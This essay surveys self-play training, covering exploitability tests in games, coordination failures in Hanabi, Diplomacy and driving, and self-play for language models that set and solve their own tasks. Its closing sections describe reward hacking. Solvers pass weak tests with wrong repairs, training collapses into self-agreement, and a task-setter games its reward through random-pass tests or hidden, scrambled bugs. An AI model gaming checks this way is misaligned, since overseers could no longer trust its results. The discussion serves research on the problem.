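Fighting games provide the test that is missing for AlphaStar. *FightLadder* (2024) introduced a set of fighting games for comparing training methods, and Ding reports the results for Street Fighter II. The researchers used five methods to train players for a match between two copies of the same character. They then froze the highest-rated player from each method and trained a new attacker against it. The two figures in each cell below are for the players on the left and right of the screen.

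| Method | Opponents in training | Best Elo rating | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent learning | The current opponent | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | The current opponent, with one side learning more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | All past opponents equally | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | An equilibrium mixture of past opponents | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
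| League | Main agents and exploiters | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, the league's best player was rated 600 points above the best player from independent learning, and the league had trained for about 14 times as many steps. But the much higher rating brought almost no extra protection. The attacker won 94% of its games against the league's player and 96% against the independently trained player, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

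The league had seemed to be fixing its weaknesses. At one stage, its main exploiter beat every earlier version of the main agent, while the current main agent beat nearly all of its opponents. As in Go, success against known attackers did not carry over to a new one.

People could also beat the trained programs fairly consistently by holding a defensive posture and landing low kicks at the right moment. But the programs were far from superhuman, and the game's built-in computer opponents beat most of them, so some of their losses reflect general weakness rather than blind spots in otherwise strong play. They were also trained on a far smaller scale than DeepMind's AlphaStar. The results count against the idea that a league or an equilibrium mixture is enough by itself to prevent blind spots, but they don't show how a superhuman player trained in a league would do.

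### Stratego without dice

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag, and wins by capturing the other side's flag. Players see an enemy piece's type only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so the leading poker methods, which compute over every possible hand, don't scale to Stratego.

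DeepMind's DeepNash aimed for an equilibrium through a method called R-NaD, which Zhang and colleagues trace to evolutionary theory. It works roughly as follows.

1. Change the payoffs to penalise moving away from a fixed reference strategy. This discourages the players from circling.
2. Train by self-play until the strategy settles.
3. Make that strategy the new reference and repeat. In theory, the strategies approach an equilibrium of the original game.

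DeepNash reached third place on the Stratego website Gravon, but Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give good reasons to discount this. Most top players had left the site, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, where its opponents did know, it won 19 games and lost 9, including to most of the highest-ranked players it met, so aiming at an equilibrium had not made it superhuman. Nobody can now measure how exploitable it was, because DeepMind says the code no longer works.

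Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which did surpass the best humans. They published it in *Nature* in September 2026, as Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, and cost less than $8,000 to train.

Ataraxos's training builds on magnetic mirror descent, which penalises large changes of strategy and departures from a reference strategy. It starts with a strong pull towards random play and large updates, then weakens the pull and shrinks the updates together. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the program became predictable, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

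After this training, a second network learned from the self-play games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. The program uses this network to choose each move.

1. The second network generates possible sets of hidden pieces, with likelier ones appearing more often.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on for up to 40 moves from these positions, using its own strategy for both sides.
3. It averages its estimates of who is winning at the end of these lines.
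4. It shifts its move probabilities towards the better moves, but not too far from the trained strategy, and draws a move at random.

The search helped only with the limit in step 4. The program had a rating of 2218 with the limited search, 2095 with no search, and 1733 when the search could depart freely from the trained strategy. Sokota and colleagues explain that the unrestricted search exploited quirks of the program's own network that other opponents didn't share. Poker programs had a similar problem when they assumed that opponents would follow the programs' own plan.

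Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer had a fair chance to look for weaknesses, because the 20 games took three weeks, he earned $100 for each win, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. In a variant with eight pieces a side, he played 50 games against a version without search, which won 26–21 with three draws. He then played 50 against a version with search, which won by more, 31–14 with five draws, even though he had already studied the program's style.

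This is much better evidence than DeepNash's record on Gravon, but a few dozen games is still far fewer than the roughly one million that an attacker played against KataGo. No one seems to have published an attempt to train an attacker against Ataraxos. The second network would be a natural target because it learned which pieces to expect by training on games between copies of the program. Sokota and colleagues tried to prepare it for unfamiliar opponents by randomly disabling parts of it during training, but an attacker might still find arrangements that mislead it.

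Stratego also shows that self-play can surpass humans without dice. Its games vary because hidden information rewards unpredictable play and the players choose a new starting arrangement each time. This variety may partly replace the exploration that dice provide in backgammon. The training target probably matters as well, since it keeps the program from becoming predictable too early.

### Plain self-play in Generals.io

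In the online strategy game Generals.io, two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base. They see only the area around their own territory and move at the same time. If hidden information makes plain self-play cycle through strategies, a program trained only against its current copy should do badly in this game.

Straka and colleagues trained such a program for seven days on four graphics chips, using no human games and rewarding it only for the final result. It came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial on the public server and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Its records against the two highest-rated humans were 189–67 and 32–18.

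The "plain" self-play here still had several features that may have prevented circling. The program earned a bonus for keeping some randomness in its choices, and each update could change its strategy only slightly. Each game also used a new random map, so training covered many different starting positions.

The version that played on the server used a running average of the network's weights over about the last thousand rounds of training. After the early stages, this average was about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest network. Straka and colleagues suspect that it retains skill against opponents that the latest network no longer meets. Averaging strategies also makes regret minimisation safe in two-player games, but averaging a network's weights has no such guarantee.

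An earlier Generals.io program settled on an overly aggressive, exploitable strategy when it trained only on wins and losses. The new one seems to have avoided this with much more training, but the only evidence is its games against opponents on the server or in arranged matches. Training an attacker against it would be a much better test. The replays are public, so researchers could also check whether the player who lost 189–67 did better as the games went on. A steady improvement might mean that the player was learning to exploit the program, while a flat record over 256 games would be mildly reassuring.

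### Card games and the choice of opponents

Legends of Code and Magic is a card game designed for AI competitions. Players build decks and then battle without seeing each other's hands. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses moves with a network alone. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) built a rival by imitating another program's play and adding search. The rival samples cards that the opponent might hold and picks the plan for its turn that does best on average across the samples.

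This search has no theoretical guarantee, because it evaluates each sample as if the hidden cards were known. The training-target explanation would suggest that the rival should be easier to exploit, but the results showed the opposite.

| Program | Win rate against ByteRL | Trained attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% |
| Rival with search, 16 samples in the attack test | 50.5% | 61.9% |
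| Rival with search, 64 samples in the attack test | 56.6% | 69.3% |

Two programs that were almost even against each other were therefore 28 points apart against a trained attacker. However, the two columns used different settings, so the exact gap is uncertain. During the attacks, the rival knew which cards were in the opponent's deck, and that knowledge had raised its win rate against ByteRL to 59.6% in other tests. In the first row of results for the rival, the match against ByteRL also used 64 samples rather than 16. Still, the results suggest that an even match is weak evidence of similar robustness.

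As with KataGo, search helped the rival but did not make it safe. The rival's attackers had stopped improving after 250 rounds of training, but KataGo's attacker also plateaued for a long time before it succeeded.

More self-play reduced exploitability in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden numbers. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against different versions of a program called Solly. The attackers earned about 1.0 units a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. These figures are again only lower bounds on how exploitable each version is.

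Neither experiment shows what happens when training includes more varied opponents. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) tested this in Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player who draws the wrong card without a defence loses at once. All the trained players competed in a league. One version of the training chose an opponent from a fixed set at least 40% of the time, instead of drawing freely from a pool that gradually filled up with the learner's past copies.

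The players with this rule did best against all four opponents from outside the league: a random player, a hand-written program and two language models. The language models won 7.3% of their games against these players, compared with 14.8% against players trained the same way but without the rule. But when the 20 best trained players faced each other, those with the rule had an average rank of 17.7, compared with 14 for those without it.

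Ananda Kumar's explanation is that a learner that mostly plays copies of itself becomes good at beating players like itself, while fixed opponents teach it to handle unfamiliar play. That fits the coverage explanation, but the evidence is weak. The random player and the hand-written program were already in the training pool, so only the language models were new opponents. The 17.7 average covers three players, all snapshots from a single training run. None of the outside opponents had trained to find weaknesses, so the experiment measured how well the players handled a range of opponents, not how easily they could be exploited.

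The same tournament is evidence that strong players don't fall into a single ranking. In 15% of the possible trios from the top 20, the results formed a cycle in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. If every result had been a coin toss, the expected figure would have been 25%. Some of these cycles are probably due to luck, because many pairs were closely matched and played only 500 games. But in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated player clearly won.

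### What the games have in common

The table brings together the main games and programs so far. "Opposed payoffs" means that the game is zero-sum.

| Game and program | Opposed payoffs | Chance | Hidden information | Training target | Test of exploitability | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backgammon (several) | Yes | Dice | No | Accurate estimates | People only | Errors in rare positions |
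| Chess (AlphaZero, Leela) | Yes | No | No | Beat latest copy | No known attack on a top engine | Misjudged fortresses |
| Go (KataGo) | Yes | No | No | Beat latest copy | Many trained attackers | Blind spots that survived repeated defences |
| Nim (AlphaZero-style) | Yes | No | No | Beat latest copy | Compared with perfect play | Failed on larger boards |
| Limit hold'em (Cepheus) | Yes | Cards | Yes | Equilibrium | Measured exactly | Almost unexploitable |
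| No-limit hold'em (2014–16 programs) | Yes | Cards | Yes | Equilibrium of a simplified game | Calculated attack | Very large losses |
| No-limit hold'em (DeepStack) | Yes | Cards | Yes | Equilibrium, recomputed during play | Same calculated attack | The attack failed |
| Six-player hold'em (Pluribus) | No | Cards | Yes | Regret minimisation | People only | Beat professionals |
| StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | Yes | Little | Yes | Beat a league | Only attackers inside training | Grandmaster level |
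| Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) | Yes, between teams | Some | Yes | Beat current and past copies | Public games | Lost 42 of 7,257 |
| Stratego (DeepNash) | Yes | No | Yes | Equilibrium | People only | Lost to most top players |
| Stratego (Ataraxos) | Yes | No | Yes | Beat latest copy, with penalties | People only | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
| Generals.io | Yes | Random maps | Yes | Beat latest copy, with a bonus for randomness | People only | Won 82.5% |
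| Street Fighter II (five methods) | Yes | Little | Simultaneous moves | Several | Trained attackers | Lost 88–100% |
| Legends of Code and Magic (ByteRL) | Yes | Cards | Yes | Self-play | Trained attacker | Lost 90.1% |
| Legends of Code and Magic (rival with search) | Yes | Cards | Yes | Imitation | Trained attackers | Lost 61.9–69.3% |
| Liar's Poker (Solly) | Only with two players | Random digits | Yes | Self-play | Trained attackers | Lost about 0.25 units a round |
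| Exploding Kittens | Yes | Cards | Yes | Beat a league | None | Trade-off between outsiders and league |

Opposed payoffs can't explain the differences in robustness, because nearly every game has them. Chance and hidden information don't predict robustness either. Both are present in limit hold'em, where Cepheus is almost unexploitable, and in Legends of Code and Magic, where ByteRL lost nine games in ten to its attacker.

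The training target is a somewhat better explanation. Cepheus, the only program here with a measured exploitability close to zero, aimed for an equilibrium. But so did the poker programs that lost heavily in 2014–16, and in Street Fighter the methods based on equilibria and fictitious play gave little protection. A suitable target combined with complete coverage, which only Cepheus had, fits these results better than the target alone.

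The table's testing column best predicts the findings. In games too large to solve, most programs that faced a purpose-built attacker lost to it. DeepStack and the later versions of the AlphaZero-style chess program that Timbers and colleagues attacked are exceptions, but both attacks could easily have missed weaknesses. Ataraxos and the Generals.io program have two of the best records in the table, but neither has faced such an attacker, and KataGo's match results would have looked just as reassuring before 2022.

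The attacks also differed too much to compare their win rates across games. The ring attacker used against KataGo took about a tenth as much computation as KataGo's own training, whereas the attack on the poker programs needed no training. A fair comparison would give every attacker the same share of its victim's training computation and let the victim search as it normally does.

Ataraxos would be a good first system to attack. Its code is public, and a tenth of its training would cost less than $800 at 2025 prices, although running its search in every game could add a lot to that. If several well-designed attacks failed, that would be the best evidence yet that self-play can produce a robust superhuman player in a game too large to solve. If one succeeded cheaply, there would be much less reason to think that penalizing predictable play prevents blind spots.

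## What changes when the players are not strict opponents

Almost every game discussed so far has exactly opposed payoffs. When players share some interests, a program can play perfectly with copies of itself and still be useless with any other player.

### Why strict opposition makes an equilibrium safe

In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other against an equilibrium opponent. Suppose the game is worth v to the first player, and two training runs reach different equilibria. The first player from run A averages at least v against anyone, and the second player from run B holds anyone to an average of at most v. When these two meet, the first player averages exactly v. Neither can gain by switching alone, so this pair is also at an equilibrium, and game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable for this reason. A program can therefore train with its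 own copies and doesn't need information about which equilibrium its opponent has learned.

This guarantee can fail with more than two players, as in the three-player game of heads or tails, or when two players share interests. For example, suppose two cars meet on a narrow road in a country with no rule about which side to use. Each driver scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise.

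| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First driver keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First driver keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one pair of drivers trains together and learns to keep left, while another pair learns to keep right. Each pair always scores 1, but if the pairs swap partners, everyone always scores 0.

Nothing in self-play favors either side of the road. If two copies each keep left with probability p, their average score is p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises towards 1 in both directions, so a small random bias early in training determines which side they settle on. If half of all runs settle on each side, drivers paired from separate runs score 0.5 on average.

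Exploitability doesn't reveal the problem. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines it for games in general as the most that a player could gain by being the only one to switch strategy. Both pairs of drivers have an exploitability of 0, yet even a well-meaning stranger can cause the failure by accident.

### Hanabi and other-play

The card game Hanabi shows the same failure on a larger scale. Players together build five stacks of cards, one per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own, and can use a turn to hint which of a partner's cards are a given colour or rank. Hints can also work as a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card.

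Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* and explained it with a game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Each self-play run settles on one of the nine, so players from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out.

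Other-play trains players to do this by randomly relabelling anything interchangeable under the rules, separately for each player, at the start of every training game. A player can no longer rely on its partner to pick the same one of the nine equal levers, so both learn to pull the tenth. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve programs with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. Two of the methods also trained their programs to predict which of their own cards they could safely play or discard.

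| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with partners from other runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The programs' scores with their training partners are almost identical, so they don't predict how well a program will work with an unfamiliar partner. In one mismatched pair, a program hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

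Other-play didn't remove every private code. One program used all colour hints to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are shuffled. Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of programs together, but these didn't score well with unfamiliar partners. A league may have the same weakness if all its members learn the same convention.

They then asked 20 people from a board game club to play one game with an other-play program and one with a self-play program. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. On the same decks, the other-play program did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in three. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a high score with similar programs is weak evidence that a program will play well with people.

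Other-play can't help the two drivers. It randomly relabels the sides, so the partner keeps left half of the time and every strategy scores 0.5. Nothing in the game distinguishes left from right, so the convention has to come from outside the game.

### Diplomacy with and without human games

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. All players give their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. The players' final scores add up to a fixed total, but two players can both gain at the expense of the other five.

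Bakhtin and colleagues' 2021 Diplomacy program, DORA, learned without human games and was superhuman in a two-player version with the same map and almost the same rules. In the seven-player game, six copies of DORA easily beat a single program that had learned from human games, but a single DORA did badly among six of those programs. Each kind of program did well among its own kind, so weakness alone doesn't explain DORA's bad result. This is good evidence that the seven-player game has several incompatible equilibria, and the two-player result suggests that the number of players was the problem.

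For their next program, Diplodocus, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but anchored it to human play. They first trained a strategy τ to imitate people. During self-play, each player then maximised

u(π) − λ KL(π, τ),

where u(π) is the expected score from strategy π, and the second term penalises moving away from human play. A large λ keeps a player close to human habits. Training used several values of λ to represent different kinds of people, but Diplodocus itself played with a small one.

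The researchers tested four programs in 200 games, each with one program and six people, whose skill ranged from beginner to expert.

| Program | Use of human games | Average score | Rank by rating, out of 43 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor throughout training, with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
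| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

An equal share of the points would be 14.3%, so DORA was roughly average among these players, far below its superhuman level in the two-player game. Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so Diplodocus's lead over DORA is convincing, but its lead over BRBot could be luck.

Starting from human games wasn't enough. Another program learned a strategy from them, then trained by self-play with nothing to keep it close to that strategy. Its moves drifted away from human play, and it scored 15% in a mixed field of programs, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

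### When people want something the rules leave out

The rules of Hanabi and Diplomacy reward roughly what the players want, but those of the Ultimatum game do not. In that game, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest positive amount.

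People don't play this way. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that most proposers offer 40% to 50% of the money and that responders often reject offers below 30%. According to *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024), people reject offers of 10% about 90% of the time.

Suppose a program has $10 to split and has learned to offer $1 by playing against money-maximising copies of itself. It would keep $9 against those copies, but with people it would average only $0.90. An offer of $5, which people typically accept, would earn it nearly $5. More self-play with the same payoffs wouldn't correct the mistake, because those payoffs leave out people's willingness to lose money to punish an unfair offer.

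### Driving learned entirely by self-play

Driving also mixes shared and separate interests, since drivers want to reach different places and nobody wants a crash. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception to the Hanabi and Diplomacy results, which suggest that self-play without human data should produce drivers who fit badly into human traffic.

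The Gigaflow simulator ran 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days on eight graphics chips. One network controlled every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The trained network beat the best specialised programs on three benchmarks, although it had not trained on any of them. Two of the benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, use recorded human traffic. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it caused and could have avoided only five of them.

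All the road users in training were copies of one network, but the simulator made them behave very differently.

- Each had its own random destination, often with stops along the way.
- Each had its own random weights for things such as avoiding collisions, obeying red lights and staying in lane. Some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic.
- They ranged in length from 0.8 to 7 metres, and they accelerated and steered differently.
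- Up to 10% sometimes braked sharply for no reason, and up to 5% sometimes failed to see other vehicles.

Each driver knew its own settings but not anyone else's, so it couldn't assume that others would behave as it would. Relabelling in other-play serves a similar purpose. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, checked that such settings change behaviour. In their version of the training, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver from the tenth of drivers who cared least about collisions, while only about 19% of random pairs would include one.

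Gigaflow's drivers also didn't have to invent all their conventions. The map gave the direction of each lane and the reward favoured following it, so the drivers never had to settle which side of the road to use. The reward also penalised running red lights. The training used no recordings of human driving, but it included human traffic rules.

Sisask and colleagues' results suggest what can happen without such a rule. They didn't reward their drivers for giving way at stop lines. In 63 tests where a car on a side road met one on the main road, the two copies never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines changed only one result. The copies had found their own way to avoid each other, which could be dangerous with a person who expects the car on the side road to yield.

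### What the driving tests leave out

The benchmarks contain less human behaviour than "recorded traffic" may suggest. In nuPlan and Waymax, a simple formula sets the other cars' speed to keep a safe gap from the vehicle ahead. Waymax cars follow the paths of recorded drivers, but they don't negotiate as people would. Pedestrians in nuPlan replay their recorded movements whatever the program does. Each scenario lasts 8 to 14 seconds. No benchmark includes a driver trained to find the program's weaknesses.

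In another test, the Gigaflow driver averaged over 3 million km between incidents, but every other road user was a copy of it set to prioritize safety. That figure is like a Hanabi program's score with its training partner. It would be more informative to put drivers from separate training runs on the same roads and check whether incidents became more common.

All of this work took place in simulation, and the driver received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of recognising them in camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended large-scale self-play to simulated images.

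*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether self-play drivers fit in with people. Its drivers learned from a much simpler reward, +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. In the test, the other cars replayed recorded human driving. Drivers trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. Adding an anchor built from 30 minutes of human driving, similar to the one in Diplodocus, cut this to 0.7%.

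The anchored driver also took longer to reach its destination, typically 64 steps instead of 38, because it no longer rushed. But it left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios compared with 0.6%. Replayed cars can't react, so these figures are only a rough guide to driving among people. The experiment doesn't show that Gigaflow needs human data, because the driver without an anchor had neither Gigaflow's detailed reward nor its varied population.

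### Conventions as part of the environment

Strict opposition between two players is therefore one of the properties that make self-play safe. It doesn't ensure that training finds an equilibrium, as KataGo's losses show, but it does make an equilibrium strategy reliable against any opponent. Without strict opposition, a program that has reached one equilibrium may still fail with people who follow a different one.

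When the players are not strict opponents, training has to cover the conventions and preferences of the people a program will meet, as well as the positions they could bring about. Random variation in training can help a program cope with unfamiliar partners, but the program can't learn from it which side of the road people drive on. It has to learn that from human examples or from rules in the environment. Language models that set tasks for one another also need human examples or such rules if people are meant to use the results.

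## What follows for AI systems that train on tasks they generate themselves

Language models can also improve by setting tasks for themselves. Researchers call this self-play, although the two players usually have different jobs. One sets a task and the other tries to solve it, and often both are the same model with different instructions. A verifier, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or another language model, decides whether the answer is right.

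### How a model learns from its own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on short Python programs that the model wrote itself. In one kind of task, the model has to predict a program's output.

1. The task-setter sees a few earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
2. A computer runs the program twice. It rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes the correct answer.
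3. The solver sees the program and the input, and tries several times to predict the output.
4. The solver earns a reward for each correct prediction. The task-setter earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles, and the cycle repeats.

In the other two kinds of task, the solver finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples.

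The task-setter's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that the reward is 0 when s is 0 or 1, because the solver learns little from a task it always or never solves. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts this formula for a model that plants bugs in software and repairs them. Its task-setter's reward is 1 − (1 + α)s when s is strictly between 0 and 1, and −α when s is 0 or 1, with α set to 0.8. Its solver's reward is 1 for a repair and −1 for a failure.

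| Solver's success rate | Task-setter's reward in Absolute Zero | Task-setter's reward in SWE-RL | Solver's average reward in SWE-RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |

Both formulas give the highest reward to tasks that the solver rarely solves. But if a task is too hard, all attempts may fail by chance. Suppose each of eight attempts succeeds with probability p. The average reward in SWE-RL is then 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸, which peaks at about 0.37 when p is 26% and falls to −0.28 when p is 5%.

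### What the main systems have achieved

Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. The "zero" refers only to the training tasks, since the models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

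*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to self-play in board games. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, all zero-sum. Although a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on these games, its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training against a fixed opponent, an older Gemini model, helped less. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from zero to 62.5%, but its progress levelled off once it had learned to exploit that opponent. In self-play, it won about half its games against a slightly earlier copy throughout training, much as Pollack and Blair had seen in backgammon.

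SWE-RL trains a model on bugs it creates in real software. The model explores a code repository in an isolated environment, finds out how to run the tests, then deletes parts of the code or undoes past improvements. It also weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. The solver gets the damaged code, with the removed tests as its specification. Automatic checks reject a bug unless it makes passing tests fail and every damaged file contributes to the failures. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It did better throughout training than the same model trained on issues and tests that people wrote or selected.

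Self-play for formal proofs has the strictest verifier, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained one model to both propose and prove theorems, because ordinary training stalls when the model finds too few correct proofs to learn from. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes the proposed theorems as "just beyond the prover's current ability".

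*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar method for much longer. The task-setter is given a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the task-setter's reward is multiplied by that score. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a model almost a hundred times larger did with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, which had practised on these same theorems for millions of attempts, but it does show that the method can take a model far beyond its starting ability.

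### Why the gains stall or collapse

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which part of the loop keeps training stable. They used output-prediction tasks like those in Absolute Zero, both in Python and in a tiny language where every program has one definite output. In some runs they removed the filter that rejects programs without a repeatable output, and in some they also replaced the solver's reward for correct answers with a reward for agreeing with itself. For this self-agreement reward, the solver answered each task 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that matched it.

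| Filter on tasks | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct answers | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

A solver that gives the same wrong answer 16 times gets the full reward for agreement, and without the filter, training settled into this behavior. In Python, rewarding correct answers didn't help without the filter either, because the training pool filled with programs whose output changed from run to run. With the filter, the reward for agreement worked almost as well as the reward for correct answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, calls collapse the default when either the filter or the reward is no longer grounded in reality, but in these experiments the filter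 mattered more than the reward.

When the filter let through just 5% of the tasks it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while its benchmark scores still looked normal. Developers who watch only benchmark scores could therefore miss the early stages of a collapse.

An exact verifier doesn't prevent every kind of stall, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is worth proving. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the task-setter produced more theorems of suitable difficulty and Lean could check all the proofs, but the solver learned less from them. More than 80% of these theorems came to have conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length.

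The Guide made only a modest difference. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with it and 65.5% without it, and their estimates vary by about 1.1 points. Showing the task-setter unsolved theorems seems to have mattered more. With neither the Guide nor those theorems, the method did no better than ordinary training on the targets.

The solver can also cause learning to stop. With one training rule, Bailey and colleagues' solver became so predictable that it proved each theorem either every time or never. The task-setter earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning too. SPIRAL's model suffered what the paper calls "thinking collapse" when training did not compare each result with the average for that role in that game. The model stopped writing out its reasoning and only stated its move, and its average score on reasoning benchmarks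 fell from 44% to 40%.

### Whether the solver can fool the verifier

Lean comes closest to the exact rules of a board game, but it only checks that a proof proves the formal statement. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) adds a check that the model has not altered the theorem it was supposed to prove. The formal statement may also be a bad translation of the original problem. Bailey and colleagues removed about a third of 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean, because another language model had classified them as impossible to prove due to translation errors.

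Software tests are weaker verifiers because they check only the cases that someone thought to include. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for tasks whose tests accept a wrong repair. It also examined a common remedy, in which one language model writes an extra test and another judges whether that test would block the wrong repair. Running the tests gave a conclusive result in 61 cases, and the judge was wrong in 30 of them. The judge marked seven of the faulty tasks as fixed, but only one was. A solver trained on faulty tasks is rewarded for wrong repairs, and more training may make it better at finding them.

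SWE-RL closes some loopholes. It restores the original test files before scoring a repair, so the solver can't pass by editing them, and it deletes the repository's history, so the solver can't look up the old code. But the task-setter still writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads their results, so unlike a chess player, it can affect how the game is scored.

A verifier also gives no feedback on behaviour it doesn't check. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero occasionally wrote alarming passages in its reasoning. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so it didn't discourage these passages.

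### How a task-setter can win without teaching anything

The solver's and task-setter's rewards in SWE-RL are only partly opposed. When the solver repairs a bug in some attempts but not others, making the bug easier raises the solver's reward and lowers the task-setter's. But a bug that is impossible to repair lowers both rewards.

The larger difference from a board game is that the task-setter can design the contest. Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable task-setter could therefore earn its best possible reward whatever the solver does. For example, if its reward is highest when the solver succeeds 20% of the time, it could design tasks that keep the success rate at 20% however the solver behaves.

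1. It could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time. No improvement in the solver would change the result.
2. A rule against random tests could block this. The task-setter could then calculate a number from the text of the solver's repair and let the test pass for 20% of the possible numbers. The same repair would always get the same result, but different repairs would still pass or fail as if at random.
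3. If someone else supplied the tests, the task-setter could hide a random failure in the software itself and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver couldn't find it.

Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy. They concede that the term doesn't strictly apply, because the solver could lower the success rate by making the code worse, although it has no incentive to do so.

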